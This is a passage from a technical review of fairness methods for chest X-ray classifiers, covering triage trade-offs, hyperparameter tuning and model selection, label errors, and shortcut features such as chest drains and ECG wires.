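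The case for equality is stronger when patients compete for something scarce. In a triage queue, each patient's place depends on everyone else's score. Suppose radiologists can read 100 X-rays urgently, and there are 100 ill patients in each of two groups. One classifier gives 70 of the urgent places to ill patients in group A and 30 to ill patients in group B. A second, less accurate classifier gives 45 to ill patients in each group and 10 to healthy people. The second finds 10 fewer ill patients in total, but 15 more in group B are seen quickly, because being worse at recognising illness in group A freed places in the queue.

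If there were enough radiologists to read every flagged X-ray immediately, the ill patients in group A who weren't flagged would lose their early reading without anyone in group B benefiting, so the objection to levelling down would apply in full.

Even in the queue, the argument supports sharing the places more equally, which does not require a worse classifier. The hospital could keep the first classifier and take the 50 highest-scoring patients from each group. Group A would then have 50 ill patients seen urgently, and group B between 30 and 50, depending on how well the classifier ranks the next 20. Parikh and colleagues also suggest adjusting thresholds after training when the features themselves do not need to be aligned. Either approach requires the hospital to know each patient's group and openly treat the groups differently, which it may be unwilling or unable to do. Training methods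 avoid this when the classifier is in use, since it sees only the image, but they can have much the same effect by shifting the scores of patients whose group the network has inferred.

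## How far do the results depend on hyperparameters and on the selection rule?

Every method described so far adds at least one hyperparameter to ordinary training, such as a penalty weight or an upweighting factor. How this hyperparameter is tuned and which selection rule is used can both change a method's measured performance, sometimes by more than the method itself does.

### Tuning with and without group labels

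In 2021, Liu and colleagues measured how the selection rule affects three methods that use no group labels in training: JTT, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. (Learning from Failure trains two models side by side, giving extra weight in the second model's training to images on which the first does poorly.) They tuned each method twice, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in per cent.

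| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |

Tuning for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and about 40 on CelebA. JTT then did worse than ERM tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Under those conditions, a network fits all its training images, and reweighting them no longer makes a difference.

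JTT still needs some group labels for choosing its hyperparameters. A hospital that has never recorded its patients' race could run JTT, but it could not tell which settings help the worst-off racial group.

The labelled set can be fairly small. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with only part of each validation set:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
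| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and a twentieth is about 60, of which perhaps seven show waterbirds on land. One more mistake among those seven lowers the group's accuracy by 14 points, so the best-scoring setting is largely a matter of chance. A twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 images, probably including only eight or nine blond men, yet JTT did as well as before. The CelebA search covered only two values of $T$ (the length of JTT's first round) and three pairings of learning rate and regularisation strength, so there may have been few bad settings to choose by mistake.

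For Waterbirds, the search in Just Train Twice tried $T$ = 40, 50 and 60 passes through the data, which is exactly the range where worst-group accuracy was high in the paper's separate test of $T$. Anyone tuning JTT on a new collection of X-rays would have to find the right range first.

### What the chest X-ray comparison searched

Zhang and colleagues list the following searches for their comparison of ten training methods.

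| Method | Setting they varied | Range | Number of values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanMatch and MMDMatch | Penalty weight | 0.1 to 100 | 13 each |
| Adversary | Penalty weight | 0.01 to 100 | 10 |
| JTT | Upweighting factor | 2 to 50 | 6 |
| Group DRO | Step size $\eta$ | 0.01 to 1 | 3 |
| FairALM | Step size | 0.001 to 0.1 | 3 |
| ERM, balanced training, separate models, ARL | None listed | – | – |

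Every run used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. The paper reports no search over the learning rate, weight decay, JTT's $T$ or the design of the adversary.

This uneven search does little to undermine the main finding about the matching penalties. They had 13 settings and balanced training had one, yet they still did not do significantly better for the worst-off group. Trying more settings for balanced training could only have made it harder to beat.

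The selection rule matters more here, because keeping the model with the highest worst-group AUROC favours weak penalties. Suppose balanced training has a worst-group AUROC of 0.845 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.15, and a matching penalty gives these invented results:

| λ | Worst-group AUROC | Equalised-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.845 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.843 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.05 |
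| 20 | 0.800 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.620 | 0.00 |

The rule that Zhang and colleagues used would choose λ = 0.1, and the penalty would look pointless. Choosing the smallest gap would lead to λ = 100 and a barely usable classifier. Choosing the smallest gap among models whose worst-group AUROC is within 0.01 of balanced training's would lead to λ = 5, which cuts the gap by two thirds with little loss of performance. The main comparison therefore can't show whether a moderate penalty would have been worthwhile. The separate experiment that increased λ step by step does address this, but the paper reports it only for "No Finding" and racial groups in MIMIC-CXR.

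The fixed learning rate raises a doubt about that experiment too. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so raising λ shrinks the diagnostic loss's share of the step. If the gradients of the diagnostic loss and the penalty are equally large at λ = 1, that share falls from half to about 1% at λ = 100. Training stopped after five checks without an improvement in worst-group AUROC, so a network under a heavy penalty may have stopped before it had learned much about disease. Some of the sharp drop in AUROC at large λ could come from stopping too early rather than being an unavoidable result of equal error rates. Nobody has tested this by training for longer or at other learning rates.

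Trying only three step sizes for group DRO probably matters little. Five checks without improvement take 1,000 steps, so every run lasted at least about 1,200 steps. With the invented losses used earlier for four age groups, even $\eta$ = 0.01 would give the oldest group half of the weight by then. Smaller step sizes would keep the weights closer to equal, which is close to balanced training. The lack of a search over weight decay is a more serious gap, since group DRO depends on regularisation. Zong and colleagues searched over weight decay, learning rate and a group-adjustment coefficient for group DRO, but group DRO still ranked slightly behind ERM.

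The result for JTT is the least secure, because Zhang and colleagues list no search over $T$, and the choice of $T$ mattered a great deal on Waterbirds. The earlier arguments about rare labels and label errors give reasons to doubt that a better $T$ would make JTT work well on chest X-rays, but it would still need to be tested.

Yang and colleagues tuned the methods more evenly, giving each one, including ERM, 12 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings. The chance that at least one of $n$ random settings falls in the best 5% of the range is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 46% for 12 settings, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. With only 12 settings, any of the six methods could have missed its best ones.

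### Three rules for choosing among the same models

Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules in their MEDFAIR benchmark. Overall selection keeps the model that performs best on the whole validation set. Minimax Pareto selection discards any model that another model equals or beats in every group and beats in at least one, then keeps the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUROC. A discarded model can't have a higher worst-group AUROC than the model that beats it, so the discarding only settles ties, and in practice the rule is the same as the one Zhang and colleagues used.

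The remaining rule, distance to optimal, selects the candidate closest to a hypothetical ideal model whose AUROC in each group equals the best that any candidate reached in that group. In this invented example, the ideal model has an AUROC of 0.90 in the larger group and 0.83 in the smaller one.

| Model | AUROC, larger group | AUROC, smaller group | Distance to ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.050 |
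| B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.041 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.060 |

Overall selection would probably keep A, since most patients belong to the larger group. Distance to optimal keeps B, and minimax selection keeps C.

Zong and colleagues applied all three rules to ordinary networks on 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. Judged by worst-group AUROC, minimax selection had an average rank of 1.49, distance to optimal 1.93 and overall selection 2.53. With three rules and 18 combinations, average ranks must differ by about 0.78 for the difference to be significant, so minimax selection clearly beat overall selection. They add that minimax selection need not significantly reduce overall AUROC, though the difference in average rank on that measure was 0.73, only just below the threshold.

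The effect on chest X-rays was small.

| Data and groups | Worst-group AUROC, overall selection | Worst-group AUROC, minimax selection | Overall AUROC, overall selection | Overall AUROC, minimax selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert, age | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.881 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| CheXpert, race | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.861 | 0.864 |
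| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.865 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.863 |

On average, minimax selection raised worst-group AUROC by 0.003 and lowered overall AUROC by 0.006. The benchmark's main results give 0.881 rather than 0.887 for CheXpert by sex, which would remove the gain in that row. The largest changes were in much smaller datasets. Worst-group AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.650 with about 300 lung CT scans grouped by age, but fell from 0.983 to 0.914 with 384 eye scans. Each of those validation sets had fewer than 40 scans, so both changes may be mostly due to chance.

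This test probably understates how much the selection rule matters for fairness methods. The search for ordinary networks varied only the learning rate, and every run already used worst-group AUROC to decide when to stop, so the candidates were fairly similar. With a penalty method, the candidates range from a nearly unchanged network to a collapsed one.

Zong and colleagues also looked up the selection rules in 17 earlier papers on fairness methods. Five do not specify one. The others use different rules, such as the lowest validation loss, the best worst-group accuracy and the best overall AUROC, so readers cannot compare the methods directly from their published numbers.

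### A larger search on other images

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has the most thorough tuning so far. It compares ERM with 13 alternatives, including resampling, group DRO and an adversarial method, on seven datasets of faces, other photographs of people, skin images and birds. Each method got 100 to 200 search runs per dataset, and the whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. It doesn't include chest X-rays or JTT.

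Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ERM network, and ordinary training choices sometimes made as much difference as the methods did. On Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs with light and dark skin as the groups, worst-group AUROC was 0.884 for ERM trained with the SGD optimiser and 0.901 for group DRO. When Tan and colleagues switched ERM to AdamW, its AUROC rose to 0.905, level with the best of the 13 alternatives. They did not rerun the alternatives with AdamW, which might have improved them too. Still, anyone comparing group DRO only with SGD-trained ERM would have credited group DRO with a gain that switching ERM to AdamW could match.

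The choice of optimiser changed the results more than batch size or network depth did in 23 of 35 cases, across seven datasets and five measures. Tan and colleagues therefore advise concentrating tuning on the optimiser and learning rate. Neither of the main chest X-ray comparisons varied the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues always used Adam, and Zong and colleagues always used SGD.

Weight decay made little difference to ERM, but this doesn't show that it matters little for group DRO. None of the two hundred runs in the search used a weight decay above 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed 1.0 on Waterbirds. Early stopping provided some regularisation, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still only 84.5%, against 84.2% for ERM. Grouping images by background alone, rather than by background and bird type, probably weakened group DRO as well.

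Good results on validation images often did not carry over to test images. Tan and colleagues compared each chosen model with tuned ERM and recorded whether it helped both groups, helped only the worse-off group, helped only the better-off group, or harmed both. The category was the same on validation and test images in only 49 of 90 cases. Group DRO harmed both groups on two of the seven datasets in validation, but on five in testing. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations to the training images and ignores patient groups, was the exception. It helped both groups on all seven datasets in both validation and testing.

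### How much of a good validation score is luck?

A calculation shows why so many apparent improvements vanish. Suppose a researcher compares settings on 50 positive and 1,000 negative validation images from the worst-off group. This is realistic for a rare label: each of the five validation parts that Zhang and colleagues made from CheXpert has about 49 positive images for fracture in Black patients. If every setting has a true AUROC of 0.85, the formula for the standard error given earlier yields

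$$\sigma \approx 0.85\,\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{1.85 \times 50}} \approx 0.034$$

Suppose one method is tuned over three hyperparameter settings and another over 13, and every setting has a true AUROC of 0.85. If the measured AUROCs scatter around 0.85 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.034, the highest of them will usually be above 0.85. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the best of $n$ settings scores $0.85 + \sigma m_n$ on average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Since $m_n$ is 0.846 for three draws and 1.668 for 13, the best of three settings would average 0.879 and the best of 13 would average 0.907. The method with 13 settings would look better by 0.028 even though all the settings are equally good.

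In practice the errors are not independent, because models tend to do poorly on the same images. Write ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two settings. The shared part of the error has no effect on which setting comes first, and the best score becomes, on average,

$$0.85 + \sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$$

The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true value.

| Number of settings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
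| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| 13 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.027 |

None of these papers reports ρ, but networks that differ in only one setting probably agree on most images, so 0.9 is a better guess than 0. With ρ at 0.9, the advantage of 13 settings over three shrinks from 0.028 to 0.009. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each setting's AUROC over five separate validation parts, which should shrink the advantage further, to about 0.004.

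An inflated validation score does not bias the reported result if researchers use it only to choose a setting and then report that setting's performance on test images. In this example, the chosen setting would have an expected test AUROC of 0.85 whether researchers chose it from three candidates or 13, so the larger search for the matching penalties did not give them a false advantage in the test results.

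Luck does make the choice itself less useful. Suppose the settings' true AUROCs do vary, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and ρ is 0.9. The part of the error that differs between settings has a standard deviation of $0.034\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.011$. The share of an apparent advantage that is real is then

$$\frac{0.005^2}{0.005^2 + 0.011^2} \approx 0.18$$

On a validation set of this size, the best of 13 settings would look about 0.020 better than the average setting but would really be only 0.0035 better. With three settings, the real gain would be about 0.002, so trying more settings helps very little.

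More positive images make it much easier to tell two models apart. If their AUROCs differ by 0.01, the standard error of the difference should be about 0.005, which takes roughly 470 positive images from the worst-off group at ρ = 0.9. Pneumothorax appears on 1.81% of Black patients' images in MIMIC-CXR, so the validation set would need about 26,000 images of Black patients, and the whole collection has fewer than 60,000.

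### What a fair comparison requires

Each method, including the baselines, should get the same number of search runs, so that differences in results reflect the methods and not the effort spent tuning them. Zong and colleagues allowed 20 runs for every method on each combination of dataset and attribute. Even this is not quite equal treatment, because ERM had one setting to search and one of its rivals had five. Twenty runs can cover 20 values of a single setting, but a grid of two values for each of five settings takes 32. If a method with many settings may need more runs to reach its best performance, the comparison should report results for several numbers of runs, since a hospital would also have to pay for them.

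A weak baseline can make almost any method look good, as Idrissi and colleagues found when they compared JTT with a well-tuned ERM. Kurian and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 0.001 and describe tuning only for their own penalty. Their method's lead over group DRO, JTT and adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that it is better. It is more convincing that all three improved on ordinary training, although a tuned baseline might have narrowed that gap too.

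Researchers should state the selection rule before they see any results, and apply it to every method. Otherwise they are free to pick a rule by its result, and in the invented λ table, three sensible-sounding rules lead to three different verdicts. One of the 17 papers in the survey by Zong and colleagues went further and reported the best test result for each measure separately. In the λ table, this would give a worst-group AUROC of 0.845 and a gap of 0.00, although no single model has both.

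Researchers should keep the test images out of every choice and, ideally, retrain the chosen setting from several new random starting points and test those networks once. They should also report how many comparisons they made. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods with balanced training on 18 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, or 162 comparisons for each measure. Even if no method were truly better, about four of the 162 would probably look significantly better by chance. An isolated success for one method, label and group is therefore very weak evidence that the method is better.

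A paper should report the results for every setting tested. If 12 of 13 penalty weights beat the baseline, a hospital with different data has a good chance of finding one that works, but if only one does, the success may not be repeatable. Johnny and colleagues reported results for all four penalty strengths in their CT study, so readers can see how much the best result depended on the strength chosen.

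### Who should choose λ?

Even a perfectly fair comparison would not determine λ, because λ expresses how much diagnostic performance someone is willing to give up for equality. If $D$ is the matching penalty, training minimises $L_{\text{diag}} + \lambda D$. A change that lowers $D$ therefore reduces the total loss if it raises the diagnostic loss by less than λ times the reduction in $D$. At λ = 5, for example, reducing $D$ by 0.002 offsets an increase of up to 0.01 in cross-entropy.

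A doctor could not judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because neither number is a count of patients. Zhang and colleagues note that their three penalties have different scales, so λ = 10 in MeanMatch is not comparable to λ = 10 in MMDMatch.

The people responsible need to see how many missed illnesses and false alarms each alternative would cause per 1,000 patients in each group. In the hypothetical cardiomegaly example, raising the youngest group's scores found 10 more cases per 1,000 patients and caused about 146 more false alarms. That is worth doing only if a missed case is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio doctors and patients can sensibly debate.

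An automatic selection rule still involves a judgement. Choosing the highest worst-group AUROC usually sets λ close to zero, which amounts to giving equal error rates almost no value in themselves. Kurian and colleagues chose penalty weights of 0.6 for their chest X-ray experiment to balance the equalised-odds gap against AUROC, but they do not say how much AUROC they would have given up to reduce the gap by a given amount. The right balance may also depend on how the classifier is used. Zong and colleagues suggest prioritising the worst-off group's performance in diagnosis, and equality between groups when patients compete for scarce resources. By that reasoning, a hospital could need different values of λ for a diagnostic aid and a triage queue.

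A hospital that uses one of these methods should therefore record which person or committee chose λ, which alternatives they saw and why they preferred their choice. The record should state the acceptable numbers of missed illnesses and false alarms in each group as well as the value of λ, because the same λ may produce a different trade-off when staff retrain the network on new images.

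## What if the labels or the groups are wrong?

A hospital that chooses λ by counting missed illnesses and false alarms relies on the labels in its test data, and the automatic "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are often wrong. The recorded groups may also be the wrong ones. Hospitals record sex, age and race, but a gap between groups may come from something nobody recorded, such as a tube in the patient's chest.

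### A radiologist checks 1,200 reports

A radiologist on Zhang and colleagues' team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the automatic labeller had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and racial group. The radiologist agreed with the label for only 64.1% of them. If that rate held across MIMIC-CXR, about 14% of all its images would have a "No Finding" label that their report contradicts.

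The labeller's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, race or combination of the two. But each combination had 200 reports, so a difference of less than about 9 percentage points between two combinations would not have reached significance. Accuracy did differ significantly by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, who are also the group with the lowest AUROC. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may partly explain the low AUROC. They add that older patients often have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder for both programs and radiologists to label.

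The radiologist did not see the X-rays, so the audit tests whether the program read the reports correctly, not whether the reports were right. In *CheXpert Plus* (2024), an expanded release of the Stanford data, automatic labels did worse when judged against two radiologists' readings of the images than against labels based on the text, so the reports may leave out some of what the images show. The audit also covers only reports marked "No Finding", so it can't show how often the program failed to give that label to healthy patients, or how accurate the pneumothorax and fracture labels are.

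A better language model could correct some of the program's mistakes, but it couldn't correct the radiologists' mistakes or add patients who never had an X-ray. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients in US emergency departments are less likely than White patients to get diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other factors.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists were not disproportionately uncertain about any group in CheXpert, and inferred that label noise is probably not a major cause of bias. But when the labeling program misses a phrase in a report, it records a wrong label without marking it uncertain, and "No Finding" has no uncertain category.

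### How wrong labels distort a measured gap

Wrong labels can make a classifier appear less accurate for one group than another when it isn't. Suppose that "No Finding" labels are right 75% of the time for the youngest patients and 50% of the time for the oldest (invented figures). A perfect classifier would disagree with every wrong label, so its measured recall would be 75% for the youngest and 50% for the oldest. A matching penalty would then push the classifier to make real errors to close this false gap.

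Wrong labels can also hide missed illness, as Bernhardt and colleagues warned, because the test counts the classifier's answer as correct when it repeats a labelling mistake. The table applies the same invented accuracies to 1,000 patients in each age group, using the actual shares of "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR. It assumes that all other labels are right, and that the classifier classifies as healthy 80% of the patients with a "No Finding" label, whether or not that label is right.

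| | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a "No Finding" label | 634 | 229 |
| Of these, really ill | 159 | 114 |
| Share of all ill patients with a "No Finding" label | 30% | 13% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Real false-positive rate | 45% | 19% |

The real gap is 26 points, compared with a measured gap of 20. Although the older patients' labels are less accurate, the younger group has nearly three times as many "No Finding" labels, so more of its ill patients have one by mistake. With other error rates, the real gap could be smaller than the measured one. If all the younger patients' labels were right and only a quarter of the older patients' were, a measured gap of 20 points would be a real gap of 7. Correcting the published gaps this way would require error rates for patients without the label as well as for those with it, and nobody has measured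 those by age.

### Deaths and length of stay

Another way to check the labels is to compare the classifier's scores with events that hospitals record more reliably. Zhang and colleagues linked 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images to hospital records and compared three outcomes between groups at the same "No Finding" score: whether the patient survived the stay, whether the whole stay lasted 10 days or less, and whether it ended within 7 days of the X-ray. The outcomes should match if the score means the same thing in every group and if group affects the outcome only through the patient's chance of having no finding.

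Calibration did not differ significantly between groups when measured against the original labels, but it did when measured against patient outcomes. Patients in the "Other" racial category died more often and had longer stays than other patients with the same score, and length of stay differed significantly by age.

That does not prove that the labels are wrong, because the assumption behind the test is doubtful, especially for age. Among patients with clear X-rays, an 85-year-old is more likely to die in hospital than a 30-year-old, for reasons that have nothing to do with the lungs. Length of stay is even harder to interpret, since a stay can be short because the patient recovered or because the patient died. About 10% of the patients over 80 died in hospital, compared with 3% of those aged 18 to 40, yet 71% of the older group and 69% of the younger stayed 10 days or less. Zhang and colleagues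 say they can't tell whether the age differences come from how hospitals treat older people or from the labels. Such a test can at most identify groups whose labels deserve a closer look.

### Neglected or mislabelled?

A training method has no access to the patient's true condition, only to the image, the label and perhaps the group. Write $Y^*$ for the true condition and $Y$ for the recorded label. Let $\alpha_g$ be the share of ill patients in group $g$ whose label is wrongly negative, and $\beta_g$ the share of healthy patients whose label is wrongly positive. If these mistakes do not depend on the image in any other way, then

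$$P(Y=1 \mid x, g) = (1-\alpha_g)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x, g) + \beta_g\,\big(1 - P(Y^*=1 \mid x, g)\big)$$

The training data determine only the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right produce the same number. Suppose that among X-rays with a certain faint shadow, 60% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones have a positive label. The shadow may be a sign of disease less often in older people, who have more old scars, and then the network should learn the difference. Or 60% of both groups may be ill, with doctors having missed a third of the cases in older people, and then the network should ignore the difference. The images and labels are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

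Jones, Castro and colleagues make this argument more generally in *No Fair Lunch* (2023). They divide the causes of dataset bias into differences between groups in how common a disease is, how it looks, and how doctors or programs label it. Any of these can make the best prediction depend on the patient's group, and telling them apart requires knowing how the hospital referred, scanned and labelled its patients.

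None of the training methods has that knowledge. Group DRO gives extra weight to a group with a high loss even if wrong labels keep the loss high, and JTT's error set mixes mislabelled images with neglected ones. Ordinary training is not safe either. Jones and Glocker report an experiment on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute in which researchers changed the labels of 25% of one group's positive training images to negative, then tested the networks on the original labels. The effect depended on how easily a network could recognise the group, because

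$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_g P(Y=1 \mid x, g)\,P(g \mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, one term dominates the sum, and the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong rule for the mislabelled one. Otherwise, all groups share one rule, and the correct labels mostly outweigh the wrong ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the groups were hard to recognise. In the mislabelled group, it fell more as the groups became easier to recognise, and the chest X-ray groups were the easiest. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a mammography study, notes that researchers have paid little attention to label errors concentrated in one group.

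Enforcing equal error rates on such labels can do more harm than not enforcing them. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. Group A has 100 people in each row of the table below, all correctly labelled. Group B has 300 people in the top row and 100 in each of the others, and a quarter of its labels in every row are wrong.

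| Features | Truth, group A | Truth, group B | Best shared classifier | Best with equal true-positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 0, 1 | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 1, 0 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 1, 1 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The best shared classifier is right about everyone in group A and 83% of group B. Its measured true-positive rates are 100% in group A and 50% in group B. Requiring these rates to be equal brings both to 50%. This lowers group A's accuracy from 100% to 50% and leaves group B's at 83%. The real true-positive rates are then 50% in group A and 67% in group B, so the real gap now favors group B instead of group A.

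### Chest drains and ECG wires

Even if the labels are perfect, the groups may be the wrong ones. Several studies found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women, and the gap remained when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Researchers suspected that differences in anatomy explained the gap, but an experiment ruled out breast shadows as the cause.

In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues looked for the cause without choosing the groups in advance. They trained networks on the NIH collection and CheXpert, then clustered images with similar features, keeping positives and negatives apart. They picked out the clusters with the best and worst Brier scores (the average squared difference between predicted probability and label). Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let trapped air out, were unusually rare in the worst cluster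 of patients with pneumothorax and in the best cluster of patients without it.

The networks apparently used the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. They gave higher scores to images with a drain in both datasets, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This is a serious fault whatever its effect on fairness, because a patient with a drain is already being treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that performance was far worse on pneumothorax cases without drains, which are the ones a hospital most needs to find.

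In a sample of 972 CheXpert images, about half of both the men and the women with pneumothorax had a chest drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A classifier that detected only drains would therefore have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, even if pneumothorax looked the same in both.

To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared AUROC by sex on CheXpert test images, before and after equalising the share of men and women with drains. The difference was significant before (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains account for most of the gap. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since the sample is small, non-experts provided many of the drain labels, and the clusters also differed in patients' other diseases.

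For atelectasis, the clusters differed in how often the images showed ECG wires, which connect a patient to a heart monitor. Olesen and colleagues looked at 100 images from each of four clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared on 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared on 50% in the worst and 99% in the best. The network seems to treat wires as a sign of atelectasis. This could explain the difference between the sexes, but it is still a hypothesis because the researchers did not repeat the balancing test for wires.

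### Which groups to train on

If drains cause a gap between men and women, training with men and women as the groups may not help. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tested this in an experiment modelled on the drain case, with pacemakers as the misleading device. The task was to detect pleural effusion in 3,225 CheXpert images. In the training data, pacemakers matched effusion (both present or both absent) in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, pacemakers and effusion were unrelated.

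An ordinary network learned the shortcut. Its accuracy was 89.8% on validation images that had the same pattern as the training data, but 65.9% on the test images. The accuracy gap between the sexes was 11.6 points on the validation images and 5.2 points on the test images. The gap between patients with and without pacemakers was 5.8 points on the validation images and 22.0 points on the test images. Anyone who looked only at the validation data would have concluded that sex was the main problem.

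The study built the same pattern into three other datasets: handwritten digits, the CelebA faces and the CivilComments texts. It compared group DRO, resampling, a network with a separate final layer for each group, and a method that aligns features within each diagnosis. It tried 12 or 15 ways of forming the groups for each method and trained 306 models in all. The next table averages the results for group DRO and resampling over the four datasets, using the CheXpert names for the attributes. Both columns compare the sexes, or their equivalent in the other datasets.

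| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Sex and effusion | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Pacemaker | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Pacemaker and effusion | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Pacemaker and effusion, half the group labels unreliable | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| Sex, pacemaker and effusion | 0.792 | 0.020 |

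Using the sexes as training groups did no better for the worse-off sex than using random groups, and slightly worse than using no fairness method. Grouping by pacemaker and effusion halved the gap between the sexes without using sex. The losses of about 0.01 are smaller than the variation between runs, and most of the average gap comes from the digits, so the table is stronger evidence of what helps than of what harms. Losses in AUROC were larger, and grouping by sex or its equivalent lowered it in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset, by as much as 0.14 for feature alignment on the digits. On CheXpert, separate final layers for patients with and without pacemakers raised AUROC by 0.07.

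The explanation offered in the paper is that reweighting works if it can make the training data resemble the unbiased test data. It goes like this:

1. Divide the images into eight cells by sex, pacemaker and effusion. In the test data, each cell holds an eighth of the images. In the training data, the cells where pacemaker and effusion match hold 23.75% each for one sex and 20% each for the other. The mismatched cells hold 1.25% and 5%.
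2. Reweighting can change how much a group counts in total, but not the mix of cells inside it.
3. If the groups are the two sexes, each already supplies half the images. Giving them equal weight changes nothing, and unequal weights leave the pacemaker just as misleading within each sex.
4. If the groups combine pacemaker and effusion, there are four, and equal weights mean that pacemakers no longer predict effusion overall. They still match on 73% of the weighted images for one sex and 36% for the other.
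5. If every cell is its own group, equal weights reproduce the test data exactly.

The paper measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p_c$ for the weighted share of cell $c$, its published values correspond to

$$\sum_{c=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \log \frac{1/8}{p_c}$$

The divergence is 0.527 for grouping by sex, 0.113 for grouping by pacemaker and effusion, and 0 for grouping by all eight cells. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two distributions, which would give 0.344, 0.098 and 0.) Test AUROC is higher when the divergence is smaller, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. Because the divergence takes only a few distinct values, these correlations mostly reflect the difference between groupings that separate the misleading images from the rest and groupings that don't.

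The explanation fits JTT less well. On CheXpert, JTT's AUROC ranged from 0.682 to 0.791 depending on which groups the researchers used to choose the final model, compared with 0.740 for ordinary training. Using the eight cells, which are ideal in theory, led them to choose the worst model. The likely reason is small sample size, since a validation set with a tenth of the images would have about four in each of the rarest cells.

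A gap between two groups is therefore a reason to look for its cause, and does not by itself justify training on those groups. The hospital should still report its results by sex, because men and women are the people affected. But before it uses sex in group DRO or a matching penalty, it should check whether the gap remains when the test images are balanced for devices, camera angle and other likely causes. Some of the disappointing results for these methods on chest X-rays may have occurred because the groups did not match the cause, though nobody has tested this in the large comparisons. The researchers in the pacemaker experiment knew what the bias was because they had created it, an advantage that hospitals lack.

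### Groups that nobody recorded

Giving a group more weight may not help, even when the classifier performs poorly on it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained networks on a random part of each dataset, then continued training on a fixed number of further images while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. For effusion on MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for older patients was the same whether all or none of the further images came from older patients, although the initial training had already included some. Neither a group's rarity nor poor starting performance on it reliably predicted whether more of its images would help. The researchers propose that a group's share matters more when the initially trained network represents that group's images clearly differently from the rest.

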